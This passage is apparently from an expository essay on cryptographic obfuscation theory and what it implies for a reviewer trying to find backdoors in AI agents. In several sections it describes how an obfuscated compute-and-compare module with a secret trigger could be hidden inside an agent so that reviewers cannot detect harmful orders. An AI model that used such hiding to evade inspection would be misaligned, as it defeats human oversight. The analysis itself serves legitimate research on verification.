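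Bitansky and colleagues replace the hidden lock with *witness encryption*, which encrypts a message so that anyone who knows a solution to a given puzzle can read it. If witness encryption exists, every family with high pseudo-entropy fails the test. Their lock still depends on the particular function, because its maker must know the function's outputs on I.

Side information that depends only on the publicly known family is harder to exploit. For this kind of side information, Goldwasser and Kalai prove an unconditional result about *filter functions*, which answer a query x only if the user also supplies valid evidence about x. They compare a filter function to an authority that certifies a user's public number only if the user can show a secret square root of it. The theorem covers filters whose evidence solves an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest problems whose solutions are easy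 to check.

Bitansky and colleagues' result from the previous section extends this to all families with high pseudo-entropy. It assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, under which nobody can tell apart the rewritten forms of two equal-sized programs for the same function. Their side information is a sealed device that accepts a program of limited size, runs it on every input in I, and applies a pseudorandom function with a secret key s to the list of results. Someone who holds the obfuscated program can feed it in and read the answer, but someone with only query access can't, because they can look up every result but have no short program to feed in.

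Bitansky and colleagues show that the device reveals nothing else by replacing the function's outputs on I with a random list Y, then swapping the device for one whose key does not determine the answer for Y. The two devices compute the same function because no program small enough to fit into them produces Y. Indistinguishability obfuscation therefore hides the swap, and the new device does not contain the answer.

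These limits are serious for cryptographers, who usually want to combine an obfuscated program with other components, but they are much less useful to a reviewer. Whoever made the lock chose the bit it releases, so the reviewer learns only what the maker already knew. A reviewer could build the sealed device without help, but would then know s and could get the same answer by querying the design on I. The reviewer gets more from the obfuscated code than from a black box, but learns nothing new about how the design behaves.

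### Functions that queries reveal completely

A function is *exactly learnable* if an efficient procedure can query it and then write a program that agrees with it on every input. For example, suppose a function takes 64 bits and reports whether an odd number of 1s fall in a secret set of positions. There are 2⁶⁴ such functions, one for each set, but 64 queries are enough to identify the right one, because an input whose only 1 is in position i shows whether i belongs to the set.

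If a function is efficiently and exactly learnable from queries, an obfuscator can hide it by delivering the learner's program. In *On Obfuscating Point Functions*, Wee (2005) states that these are the only functions that can be hidden under the strictest standard, which lets inspectors output any text instead of a single bit. One such inspector copies out the obfuscated program, and a simulator that matches it has to be a learning procedure.

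*On White-Box Cryptography and Obfuscation* (Saxena and Wyseur, 2008) allows the obfuscated program a negligible chance of error and requires only that it hide a randomly chosen member of the family. Under these looser terms, any family that can be hidden from an inspector with unrestricted output must at least be *approximately learnable*, meaning that a learner can produce a program with a reasonable chance of being right on a random input. A password check is approximately learnable, since a program that always answers "no" is wrong on only one input, but it is not exactly learnable. The same is true of the backdoor function C. A reviewer who tests a design on random inputs and concludes that it always behaves well has learned it approximately.

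Changing a function's answer on a single input is enough to destroy exact learnability. Suppose a designer reverses the answer of the 64-bit function above on one random input α. The same 64 queries will almost certainly still identify the secret set, and the resulting program will be right everywhere except at α. Finding α takes about 2⁶³ tries on average. The learnability of a class of functions therefore helps a reviewer only if the reviewer already knows that the design belongs to that class. Queries cannot establish this, but the form of the design sometimes can. If the design is a bare list of 64 yes-or-no entries, one for each position, interpreted by a fixed public program, it has no room to encode an exception.

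### Functions whose code can keep a secret

The password check that Diffie and Hellman described stores only f(password) for a one-way function f, which comes close to hiding a point function. One-wayness alone does not make the check a virtual black box, because f(password) could still reveal half of the password even if the whole password is hard to recover.

Lynn, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2004), in *Positive Results and Techniques for Obfuscation*, avoid the problem by using a *random oracle*, an imaginary public function R that returns an independent random string for each new input. The obfuscated program for the secret x stores R(x) and checks whether R(y) equals it. An inspector who reads the code sees a random string with no visible connection to x until they evaluate R at x. A simulator can reproduce what the inspector sees by supplying any random string and querying the point function,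 each time the inspector evaluates R at some y, to check whether y is the secret. Lynn and colleagues also hide more complex access control this way. In practice, a programmer would use a real hash function for R, but the proof does not automatically carry over because an attacker can study the hash function's code.

Other constructions avoid the random oracle but need stronger assumptions. Canetti's 1997 construction relies on a strong variant of the Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is that certain problems involving exponents in modular arithmetic are hard. According to Goldwasser and Kalai, it works even if the inspector has side information related to the secret. Wee stores the output of a one-way permutation (a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output) and assumes that the permutation is exceptionally hard to invert. He also proves that a construction like his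 needs some assumption of this kind. Goldwasser and Kalai doubt that his version remains secure if the inspector has side information related to the secret, but they prove that any obfuscator for point functions remains secure against unrelated side information if the secret is chosen at random.

Canetti's and Wee's constructions satisfy a slightly weaker definition, in which the simulator's error may be any fixed 1/p(k) instead of negligible. The difference matters little for what is possible in principle, since Barak's impossibility result also holds under the weaker definition. Wee's most relevant extension for the backdoor question covers point functions that return a longer message on the secret input, as the function C does.

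None of these schemes protects a secret that people can guess. For example, there are about 309 million (26⁶) strings of six lower-case letters, so an inspector who evaluates the hash function a billion times a second can try them all in about a third of a second. The virtual black box definition allows this, because someone with only query access could make the same guesses.

Point functions are a very small class. In 2017, cryptographers found a way to hide a much larger one. Wichs and Zirdelis (2017), in *Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE*, treat programs that carry out an arbitrary efficient computation f on the input and compare the result with a target y. If they match, the program returns a message z, and otherwise it returns nothing:

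P(x) = z if f(x) = y, and "no" otherwise.

The obfuscated program reveals nothing about f, y or z, as long as y is hard enough to predict for someone who knows f and z. Goyal, Koppula and Waters reached essentially the same result independently and called it "lockable obfuscation".

Both constructions rely on *learning with errors* (LWE), the problem of recovering a secret from many linear equations in modular arithmetic, each off by a small random amount. Cryptographers have studied it heavily. Wichs and Zirdelis describe their construction as the first obfuscation of complex programs under a standard assumption.

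A toy version with numbers modulo 97 shows the main idea. Suppose that f has three output bits and the target y is 101. The designer assigns two numbers to each output position, one for each value of the bit:

| Output position | If the bit is 0 | If the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 71 |
| 3 | 8 | 22 |

The table entries look random, but the three that correspond to the target, 101, are 40, 35 and 22, which add up to 97, or 0 modulo 97. The encoded program lets a user compute f step by step without seeing the output bits. The user ends up with one number for each output bit, which is the matching table entry multiplied by an unknown factor that depends on the input, plus a small error. Suppose the factor is 29. If the hidden output is 101, the three numbers add up to 29 × 0 plus a small error, and the user can tell from the near-zero result that the output matches the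 target. If the output is 100, the table entries add up to 83, and 29 × 83 is 79 modulo 97. This is not close to zero, so the program outputs "no".

With three bits, anyone who had the table could try all eight combinations. The real scheme uses large matrices instead of single numbers and a target with far more possible values. If y is unpredictable, nobody can tell that one combination of matrices cancels out. Wichs and Zirdelis first build the scheme for a restricted type of program, then extend it to all efficient computations using fully homomorphic encryption.

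Programs like these are *evasive*. For any input chosen in advance, they answer "no" with overwhelming probability. *Lecture 9*, a set of notes from a 2025 course at the University of Toronto, points out that a simulator therefore doesn't need to query them and can assume that every answer is "no". The inspector learns from the obfuscated code only what it could have learned without access to the program.

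Wichs and Zirdelis ask why a program would be useful if nobody could find an input it accepts. They answer that the guarantees serve different users, because only someone who knows the secret value y can find such an input. Similarly, the designer of a backdoor knows how to trigger it and a reviewer does not.

A designer could put an obfuscated compute-and-compare program inside an otherwise readable agent and have the agent obey any message the program returns. A reviewer would see the module and that the agent obeys it, but couldn't determine which inputs release the message, or whether the message is a harmful order or a maintenance note of the same length. The trigger need not be one exact phrase. Suppose the module releases its message when 100 fixed bits of a hundred-character, 800-bit input match a random 100-bit string. Then 2⁷⁰⁰ different inputs set it off, but a random input does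 so with a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

There is no general theorem that every rare behavior can be hidden. Wichs and Zirdelis note that earlier work had shown that not all evasive functions can be hidden from inspectors with side information. They presented the first large class of evasive functions known to be hideable.

### Whether resistance to hiding protects reviewers

The impossibility results show that some functions leak from any working code, but the known constructions give no reason to think that dangerous functions do, or that a careful enough inspector will always find them. Barak's functions leak through the component D, which nobody hiding a backdoor would include, and the modified signature scheme leaks its key because every signature includes a masked copy of it.

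An inspector cannot tell from a design's complexity whether it will leak. No obfuscator can hide every shallow threshold circuit, but Wee's method hides the backdoor function C, which is one of these circuits. A designer can therefore choose a circuit from this class that does not leak.

Goldwasser and Kalai think it unlikely that most programs of interest can be obfuscated. This is a reasonable conclusion under their definition, by which obfuscation fails if the code and some piece of side information together reveal even one bit that queries would not, whether or not that bit is useful. Saxena and Wyseur distinguish "useful" from "useless" leaks, and prove that for any program family that is not approximately learnable, there is a contrived setting in which the obfuscated program leaks something useful. They also show, under reasonable assumptions, that one such family has an obfuscator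 that is secure in a setting of practical interest. None of these works proves what a reviewer would need, which is that harmful behavior leaks in the ordinary setting of a review.

Behavior that appears only on rare inputs looks much more like the functions that designers can hide, but only if the designer knows the trigger and the reviewer can't guess it. If an agent turns harmful after a certain date, a reviewer can find the trigger by setting the clock forward, since a century contains only about 36,500 days. A random 128-bit password can't be guessed, but somebody has to send it to the agent, and the reviewer could try to prevent that even without knowing the password.

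Much of what worries people about advanced agents is neither a planted key nor a response to one secret input. An example is a tendency to mislead users whenever doing so is advantageous. Ordinary tests might reveal this tendency if the testers could recognize it. The theorems about leaking and hiding do not establish whether reading the code would reveal it when the tests did not.

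## What reading a program can tell that running it cannot

Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which hold for all programs or for none.

Rice's theorem depends on programs that may run forever. A circuit always finishes, so anyone with unlimited time could answer any question about its function by running it on every input. An inspector has limited time, so the useful question is whether anything they can quickly decide about the function by reading the circuit could also be decided quickly by running it.

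### Rice's theorem for circuits

We can't simply replace "no procedure" with "no efficient procedure". Whether a circuit outputs 0 on the all-zeros input is a non-trivial property, and an inspector can decide it by running the circuit once. But the code is no help here, because a single query is enough. Barak and colleagues conjectured that this is always so:

Let L be a set of circuits that contains either both or neither of any two circuits that compute the same function. If an efficient randomized inspector can decide whether any circuit C is in L by reading it, then some efficient procedure can decide this using only queries to C and the size of C. Both must be right with probability above 2/3 on every circuit.

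The condition on L excludes facts about the text, such as how many gates a circuit has.

Barak and colleagues could not settle this conjecture, but they refuted a more general one, in which the inspector only has to be right on circuits of some specified kind. If one-way functions exist, the unobfuscatable family from the previous section is a counterexample. The inspector must decide whether the first bit of a circuit's secret string is 1. This is easy with the code, from which the inspector can recover the original circuit, but infeasible with queries alone.

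The original conjecture is not refuted, because its inspector must also handle circuits outside the family. The recovery procedure still outputs something for those circuits, but its output may depend on how the circuit is written as well as on what it computes. The inspector could try to check whether the recovered circuit computes the same function as the given one, but nobody knows an efficient way to do this for arbitrary circuits.

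### The black-box hypothesis

*Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) calls the surviving conjecture the black-box hypothesis and relates it to *circuit satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. A reviewer looking for a backdoor faces the same problem. If the reviewer can write a circuit that recognizes harmful outputs, they can attach it to the design, and the combined circuit will output 1 exactly on the inputs that cause harm.

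Someone with only query access needs about 2ⁿ queries to decide satisfiability for n-bit inputs. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard for someone who has the code. If it were easy with the code, the black-box hypothesis would be false, so a proof of the hypothesis would also prove that P differs from NP. Impagliazzo and colleagues argue that the hypothesis is also hard to refute. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false if and only if satisfiability is at least somewhat easy.

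As evidence, they show how to turn an inspector who gains from reading code into one who can detect triggers. Suppose an inspector can tell from any circuit's code whether it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. Queries cannot settle this unless they cover every input, because changing the output on one untested input would change the answer. If a circuit outputs 1 on at most one input, that number is odd exactly when the circuit has a trigger. A randomized technique due to Valiant and Vazirani turns any circuit C into a list of n circuits. If C never outputs 1, neither does any circuit on the list. If C outputs 1 on some input, then with probability at least 1/2 some circuit on the list outputs 1 on exactly one input. The inspector can then check whether any circuit on the list outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs.

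The method also works for other properties. Call a property *sensitive* to an input of a function f if changing f's answer on that input changes whether f has the property. Suppose that f has a small circuit and that the property is sensitive to s of its 2ⁿ inputs. To test a circuit C′ from the list:

1. Shift the inputs of C′ by a random string, so that its trigger, if it has exactly one, falls in a random place.
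2. Combine the shifted circuit with the circuit for f, so that f's answer flips wherever the shifted circuit outputs 1.
3. Ask the inspector whether the combined circuit has the property, and compare the answer with the answer for f.

If C never outputs 1, nothing flips and the two answers agree. If C outputs 1 on some input, the test detects this with probability at least ½ × s/2ⁿ. For properties that depend only on how many inputs give a 1, there is always a suitable f with s at least half of 2ⁿ. Each run then detects it with probability at least ¼, and the probability that 50 runs all fail to detect it is below one in a million.

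In the main theorem of Impagliazzo and colleagues, s can be a much smaller share of the inputs, as long as it grows exponentially with n. If an inspector can efficiently decide such a property from code, then circuits of subexponential size can solve satisfiability. These circuits have f built in, and the theorem gives no method for finding f. It also doesn't cover every way the hypothesis might fail, since a property could be hard to decide from queries without being this sensitive at any simple function.

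*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, by Chapman and Williams (2021), still describes the full hypothesis as a major open problem, but proves versions of it for weak inspectors. One version covers inspectors that are circuits of moderate size with a fixed number of layers. Such an inspector can't tell whether a string y contains an odd number of 1s. Given any circuit that has a property and another that lacks it, one can write, for each y, a circuit that counts the 1s in y and then behaves like the first if the count is odd and like the second if it is even. An inspector that could detect the property from the code could also tell whether y has an odd number of 1s, so no such inspector can detect any non-trivial property of the function. Real inspectors are much stronger, since they can at least run the design.

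Reading can be far more useful if designs must follow a restrictive format. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of *read-once branching programs*, which are flowcharts that test each input bit at most once along any path. Such a program outputs 1 on some input exactly when a path leads from its start to an exit marked 1. An inspector can quickly search the chart for such a path, while someone who can only run the program may need exponentially many tries. In an unrestricted flowchart, the path found might require the same bit to be 0 at one step and 1 at another, in which case no input would follow it.

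### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11 percent of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) states this idea as a precise conjecture about circuits. The Center looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, and its research plan relies partly on such explanations existing.

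The conjecture concerns *reversible* circuits, in which every gate turns different inputs into different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits to 3n bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time checker V, which receives C and a string π, such that:

- whenever P(C) is true, V accepts some π whose length is polynomial in the size of C;
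- for 99 percent of random reversible circuits C, V accepts no π.

The string π is the explanation. For example, one circuit with the property flips every bit, so an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Pointing this out would be a sufficient explanation.

For n = 20, there are 2⁴⁰ inputs ending in 20 zeros. A random shuffling of all the strings would send each of these inputs to an output ending in 20 zeros with probability 2⁻²⁰, so about a million should land there. The chance that none do, and so that the property holds, is roughly e^(−2²⁰), or 10^−455,000. The Alignment Research Center suggests drawing random circuits with n² layers of n gates, and for n = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 of these. So if random circuits behave like random shufflings, we shouldn't expect even one of them to have the property by chance.

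The Center first considered the property that an ordinary circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. But V could check this well enough with a few random tests and no explanation. Many natural kinds of random circuit also nearly always compute a constant function, so the property would not be surprising.

### Explanations that fall short of proof

V may accept explanations for circuits that lack the property. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. By the same kind of estimate, such a circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. V has to accept an explanation for every circuit that has the property, and the only structure to point to may be that the first n bits are left alone. V would then also accept this explanation for the 63 percent of such circuits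 that lack the property.

If V had to reject every circuit that lacks the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would imply that every circuit that never outputs 1 has a short proof of that fact. Any circuit C with n-bit inputs can be turned into a reversible circuit on three n-bit strings x, y and z that leaves all three unchanged if C(x) = 1 and otherwise flips every bit of z. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when C(x) = 1, so the new circuit has the property exactly when C never outputs 1.

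Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ. If they do, even a V that satisfies the conjecture must accept explanations for some circuits built this way from a C with a trigger. The 99 percent condition covers only random circuits, so it does not protect the reviewer against a backdoored design.

### Finding an explanation

Even when a good explanation exists, the inspector may not be able to find it. Suppose a designer takes the circuit that flips every bit and scrambles it with a strong obfuscator known to be correct. The original circuit and the obfuscator's coin tosses make a short explanation, because a checker can rerun the obfuscator with them and see whether it produces the same scrambled circuit. The designer has both, but an inspector with only the scrambled circuit would have to break the obfuscation to find them.

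The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that if somebody could hide a neural network's workings using indistinguishability obfuscation, which most cryptographers believe is possible, standard analysis of the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record each structure as it appears, which a reviewer who receives only a finished design cannot do.

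### Attempts to settle the conjecture

The Center formulated the conjecture in 2023. According to the online discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, its researchers had proved a similar statement about graphs with unusually many triangles, but judged that setting too simple to be interesting. They also generated small reversible circuits with the property P and found that the reason was obvious in each case. This result is weak evidence about large circuits, and weaker still about circuits deliberately written to be confusing.

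One commenter objected that most true mathematical statements are arbitrary, with no explanation shorter than "we checked it and it's true". The Center's researchers replied that the conjecture covers only properties so unlikely that no circuit should have them by chance. This answers examples like a simple program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, but it doesn't show that the extreme cases always have explanations.

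Refuting the conjecture would be a major result. If NP equals coNP, a suitable V exists, so a refutation would prove that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P and NP differ. The essay *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) makes this point, though its author is inclined to think the conjecture false. It also shows that, under an extra assumption, V could reject any chosen share below 100 percent of the circuits that lack the property, though V might need exponentially more time as that share rises. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

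Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, prepare a version of the conjecture for neural networks. This requires random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, like those of a random function. They show that very wide, deep networks behave this way exactly when the nonlinear function applied by each unit averages zero over normally distributed inputs. ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't meet this condition, but it does if we subtract about 0.4 from its output. The unlikely property they propose is that no input in a given set makes all of the network's outputs negative. Their theorem applies to random networks before any training.

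The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling does. For one simple type of network, the Center now has an algorithm that estimates the average output from the weights more efficiently than running the network on random inputs, at least on average over random weights. So reading can beat running for some questions, but a rare trigger barely changes the average output, so a better estimate of that average may not reveal one. The Center also admits that it doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and using it to improve such estimates.

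### What each outcome would mean for an inspector working alone

If the black-box hypothesis is true, no efficient inspector can tell for every design whether it has a trigger. But the hypothesis doesn't rule out an inspector that sometimes answers "cannot tell" and is right whenever it gives another answer, which could be enough for a reviewer. Such an inspector could recognize a backdoor written in the obvious way, and could clear designs in a sufficiently restrictive format. A designer hiding a backdoor would aim for "cannot tell", so the reviewer would have to reject every design that gets this answer, including harmless ones.

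If the hypothesis is false, there is at least one question about functions that reading always settles quickly and queries do not, but that question might not interest a reviewer. Even if the theorem of Impagliazzo and colleagues then applied, the resulting search for triggers might be too slow. For 800-bit inputs, the subexponential formulas 2^√n and 2^(n/log₂ n) give about 330 million and about 10²⁵, and only the first is practical.

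If the no-coincidence conjecture is true, a design with an extremely unlikely property of the right kind has a short explanation, but an inspector working alone might have no way to find it. Dunbar and Aaronson would take the conjecture's truth as evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure. That is a reasonable hope for networks that nobody has deliberately scrambled, but the conjecture does not guarantee that an efficient inspector could detect the structure.

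If the conjecture is false, then for any checker that rejects 99 percent of random circuits, some circuits have the property P but no short explanation that the checker accepts. Dunbar and Aaronson would treat this as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and probably exist inside AI models. This goes further than the mathematics, because the conjecture could fail only on circuits so rare that neither training nor a human designer would produce them. If real designs did include inscrutable circuits, a reviewer who required an explanation would have to reject some safe designs because even their designers could not explain them.

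## What indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can turn every program into a virtual black box, then proposed a weaker goal called *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. It requires that when two programs compute the same function, nobody can tell from the obfuscated version which of the two the obfuscator started from. The virtual black box definition instead compares reading a program with running it.

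### The definition

An indistinguishability obfuscator O must preserve the function of every circuit and enlarge it by at most a polynomial factor, as a virtual black box obfuscator must. The condition on secrecy is different:

For any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and compute the same function, O(C₀) and O(C₁) are computationally indistinguishable.

In symbols, | Pr[A(O(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] | is negligible for every efficient inspector A.

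For example, take two circuits whose input x is a whole number from 0 to 255 (8 bits). One squares x and subtracts 1. The other computes x − 1 and x + 1 and multiplies them. They agree on every input because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1), so both turn 7 into 48. If one circuit is smaller, the designer adds idle gates to it until the sizes match. A referee tosses a coin to choose one of the circuits, obfuscates it with O, and gives the result to an inspector who already has both originals. If O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, the inspector's chance of identifying the chosen circuit is at most negligibly better than one half.

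The obfuscator therefore hides which formula the designer used, but anyone can still tabulate the function with 256 runs. If the designer changes one of the circuits to output 0 on input 200, the definition no longer applies to the pair, and an inspector can tell them apart by trying that input.

The same reasoning applies to any information that doesn't affect the output, such as the unused credit card number in Barak's example. A circuit of the same size with a different number computes the same function, so the obfuscated program can't reveal which number was there.

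Every virtual black box obfuscator also satisfies the iO definition. If an inspector could tell O(C₀) from O(C₁), a simulator with only query access would have to behave differently on C₀ and C₁. It can't, because the two circuits answer every query identically.

### An obfuscator for anyone with unlimited time

Barak and colleagues gave a simple indistinguishability obfuscator. It lists all circuits in a fixed order, shortest first, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as the circuit it received. Given either circuit for x² − 1, it outputs the same result, so even an inspector with unlimited time can't tell which one the obfuscator received. The search is too slow to use in practice, since there are more than 10¹⁶⁰ ways to wire up just 50 AND and OR gates on eight inputs.

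If P equals NP, however, an efficient algorithm can find the first equivalent circuit. Efficient iO would then exist even though one-way functions would not, and almost no other cryptography would be possible. So the existence of iO does not by itself imply that any problem is hard.

*One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, by Komargodski, Moran and colleagues, determines how much has to be added. It begins with obfuscators that never make mistakes. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0, and let f(r) be the text the obfuscator produces from Z using coin tosses r. Suppose somebody could invert f, and consider any other circuit C of the same size.

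- If C never outputs 1, it computes the same function as Z. Its obfuscated form looks like an obfuscated form of Z, so the inverter will find coin tosses that produce it from Z about as often as usual.
- If C outputs 1 on some input, no such coin tosses exist, because obfuscating Z always gives a circuit that always outputs 0.

How often the inverter succeeds would therefore reveal whether C ever outputs 1, which is the satisfiability problem from the previous section. So if that problem is hard, f is a one-way function. For obfuscators that occasionally produce a wrong program, Komargodski and colleagues need a longer argument in which they obfuscate Z twice. They conclude that one-way functions exist if an efficient iO exists and there is an NP problem that each efficient randomized procedure can solve at only finitely many input lengths.

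An efficient obfuscator almost certainly can't hide its starting point from inspectors with unlimited time as well as the slow one does. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, show this using very simple formulas. Let φ be a formula that is never true, and let ψ be a formula of the same size that is already known to be never true. If the obfuscator hid the difference perfectly, it would produce the same texts from both with the same probabilities. Some coin tosses r for φ and r′ for ψ would then give identical outputs, and anyone could check this by running the obfuscator twice. The pair (r, r′) would be a short proof that φ is never true. Every never-true formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Goldwasser and Rothblum derive a similarly unlikely consequence if the hiding is only nearly perfect. The security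 of an efficient iO must therefore depend on limits to the inspector's computing power.

### Why no other obfuscator hides more

An iO hides which of two equivalent programs the designer started from. Goldwasser and Rothblum prove that, if the designer pads the program first, an efficient iO also hides any secret that any other obfuscator could have hidden. Let B be another obfuscator and C a circuit, and let C⁺ be C with idle gates added until it is as large as B(C).

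1. C⁺ and B(C) have the same size and compute the same function, so O(C⁺) and O(B(C)) are computationally indistinguishable.
2. Suppose that an efficient inspector can extract some secret from O(C⁺). The same inspector must succeed about as often on O(B(C)).
3. Anyone who holds B(C) can run O on it and then use that inspector. They can therefore extract the secret from B(C), so the rival did not hide it either.

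Goldwasser and Rothblum call an obfuscator *best-possible* if anything an efficient procedure can learn from the obfuscated circuit O(C₁) can also be learned efficiently from any circuit C₂ that has the same size and function as C₁. They prove that every best-possible obfuscator is an indistinguishability obfuscator, and that the converse holds for efficient obfuscators.

The argument fails for the slow obfuscator because nobody can carry out step 3 with it. For a password check, the first equivalent circuit in the list compares the input with the password, so anyone can read the password. Wee's construction, from two sections ago, hides the password under a strong assumption. An inefficient obfuscator can therefore satisfy the iO definition and still hide less than another obfuscator.

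If C has 1,000 gates and the rival would produce a circuit with a million, the designer has to pad C to a million gates before applying iO. Otherwise, the proof compares O(C) only with other programs of about 1,000 gates, and perhaps none of those hides the secret.

With enough padding, positive results about other obfuscators also apply to iO. Since Wee's method can hide a point function that returns a message, iO can hide it too. The same holds for the compute-and-compare programs of Wichs and Zirdelis, if learning with errors is as hard as cryptographers think. The designer doesn't have to run these methods or even know about them, as long as they exist and the padding leaves room for their output.

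### What it does not promise

The best-possible result only compares the obfuscated program with other programs that compute the same function, and even the best of these may hide little. Goldwasser and Rothblum acknowledge that their definition gives "no absolute guarantee" about what the obfuscated program hides.

They illustrate this with flowcharts that test the input bits in a fixed order, a special case of the read-once programs described in the previous section. Every function has a unique smallest flowchart of this kind, which can be computed efficiently from any other. An obfuscator that outputs the smallest flowchart is perfect by the iO standard, since it produces the same output for all equivalent flowcharts. But in the smallest flowchart for a password check, only one path leads to "yes", and anyone who follows it can read off the password. The obfuscator is the best possible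 among those whose output must be a flowchart of this type, yet it does not hide the password at all. An obfuscator that may output any circuit can hide the password much better.

An inspector can recover the secret and original source of any function in Barak and colleagues' unobfuscatable family from any circuit that computes it, including one produced by iO. This doesn't conflict with the best-possible result, because every other obfuscator fails on these functions too.

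iO meets the virtual black box definition if the simulator has unlimited time. The simulator can then query the circuit on every input, find the first circuit of the same size that computes the same function, obfuscate it, and run the inspector on the result. Under iO, the inspector's answer will be practically the same as on the real program. So the code produced by iO reveals nothing beyond what somebody with unlimited time could learn by running the program. Such a person could learn a great deal, including any password the program accepts.

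An encryption program with a stored key K raises the same difficulty. A program with a different key usually computes a different function, so the definition doesn't apply to the pair. To prove that iO protects a secret, a designer has to find a second program that computes the same function without containing the secret, or find a way to handle programs that compute slightly different functions.

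### Programs that differ on a few inputs

In *On Extractability Obfuscation*, Boyle, Chung and Pass extend the guarantee to programs that differ on only a few inputs. They show that if an inspector can tell the obfuscated forms of two such programs apart, somebody can use the inspector to find an input on which the programs differ.

Suppose two circuits, C₀ and C₁, accept 8-bit inputs and give different outputs only on input 200. A searcher has both circuits but doesn't know where they differ. The searcher also has an inspector that outputs 1 more often when given the obfuscated circuit O(C₁) than when given O(C₀), but doesn't know how the inspector works.

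The searcher first writes a circuit M that behaves like C₀ on inputs 0 to 127 and like C₁ on inputs 128 to 255. Since C₀ and C₁ differ on only one input, M must compute the same function as one of them. Here that input is 200, so M computes the same function as C₁. The iO guarantee then applies to M and C₁, and the inspector must output 1 about as often on O(M) as on O(C₁). The searcher can run the inspector many times on fresh obfuscations of M to see which of the two circuits M resembles, and so learns that the difference lies somewhere from 128 to 255.

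The next circuit switches from C₀ to C₁ at input 192. It again resembles C₁, so the difference lies at 192 or above. A circuit that switches at 224 resembles C₀, so the difference lies below 224. After eight such steps, 200 is the only input left.

The search takes one step per input bit, so it is practical even for long inputs. Suppose the inputs have 800 bits and the inspector outputs 1 in 51 percent of runs on O(C₁) and 49 percent of runs on O(C₀). Then 100,000 runs per step are more than enough to tell the two rates apart, and the whole search takes about 80 million runs. Trying inputs at random would take about 2⁷⁹⁹ tries on average. The only technical requirement is that all the circuits have the same size, so the designer must have padded C₀ and C₁ enough to make room for the comparison that decides which one to follow.

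The search is harder when the programs differ on several inputs, because M may then agree with neither C₀ nor C₁, and the inspector's advantage can split between the two halves. If it halved at every step, an advantage of 2 percentage points would fall to less than one in 50,000 after ten steps, and the searcher would soon be unable to measure it. Boyle and colleagues observe that whenever the advantage splits, the set of differing inputs splits too. If there are d differing inputs and the total advantage is ε, at least one half must still have an advantage of about ε/d or more per differing input. The searcher therefore follows every branch in which the advantage stays above a threshold somewhat below ε/d, and drops the others. At most a polynomial number of branches survive, and at least one leads to an input on which the programs differ.

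The theorem has three conditions:

- The number of differing inputs, d, must be at most polynomial in the security parameter. The searcher's running time grows with d.
- The inspector's advantage must be *noticeable*, meaning at least 1/p(k) for some polynomial p.
- The searcher must have the code of both original programs. Boyle and colleagues show that no general-purpose obfuscator can satisfy a version in which the searcher may only query them.

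If d is larger than any polynomial, the inspector's advantage could be split among so many inputs that changing the answer on any one of them has a negligible effect. A search could then end at two circuits that differ on a single input but that the inspector cannot tell apart. An obfuscator whose guarantee holds without this restriction on d is an *extractability obfuscator*, a slight relaxation of what Barak and colleagues called differing-inputs obfuscation. It is stronger than iO, and later work gives reasons to doubt that it can exist for all programs if the inspector may have arbitrary side information.

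Under the theorem's conditions, telling the obfuscated programs apart is as hard as finding a differing input, up to polynomial factors. Anyone who can find such an input from the two original programs can run the obfuscated program on it and see which one it is. The theorem proves the converse, that anyone who can tell the obfuscated programs apart can also find a differing input.

Consider a password check that stores f(password), where f is a one-way permutation, and a program of the same size that always answers "no". They differ on exactly one input, the password. Anyone who reads the check's code can see that it accepts some input, but not which one. Indistinguishability obfuscation hides even the fact that an accepted input exists, because an inspector who could tell the two obfuscated programs apart could be used to invert f. A reviewer checking a design for a backdoor is in much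 the same position.

iO can sometimes hide programs that fail the condition on d. The backdoor module from two sections ago, with its 100-bit trigger pattern, releases its message on 2⁷⁰⁰ inputs, far too many for the theorem of Boyle and colleagues. Wichs and Zirdelis can hide this module under their own assumption, so by the best-possible argument iO can also hide it, given enough padding.

### Hiding a key by removing part of it

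In *How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2014), Amit Sahai and Brent Waters showed how to use iO for programs that need a secret key on every run. One of their examples turns private-key encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, into public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. Diffie and Hellman had wanted a one-way compiler for this purpose.

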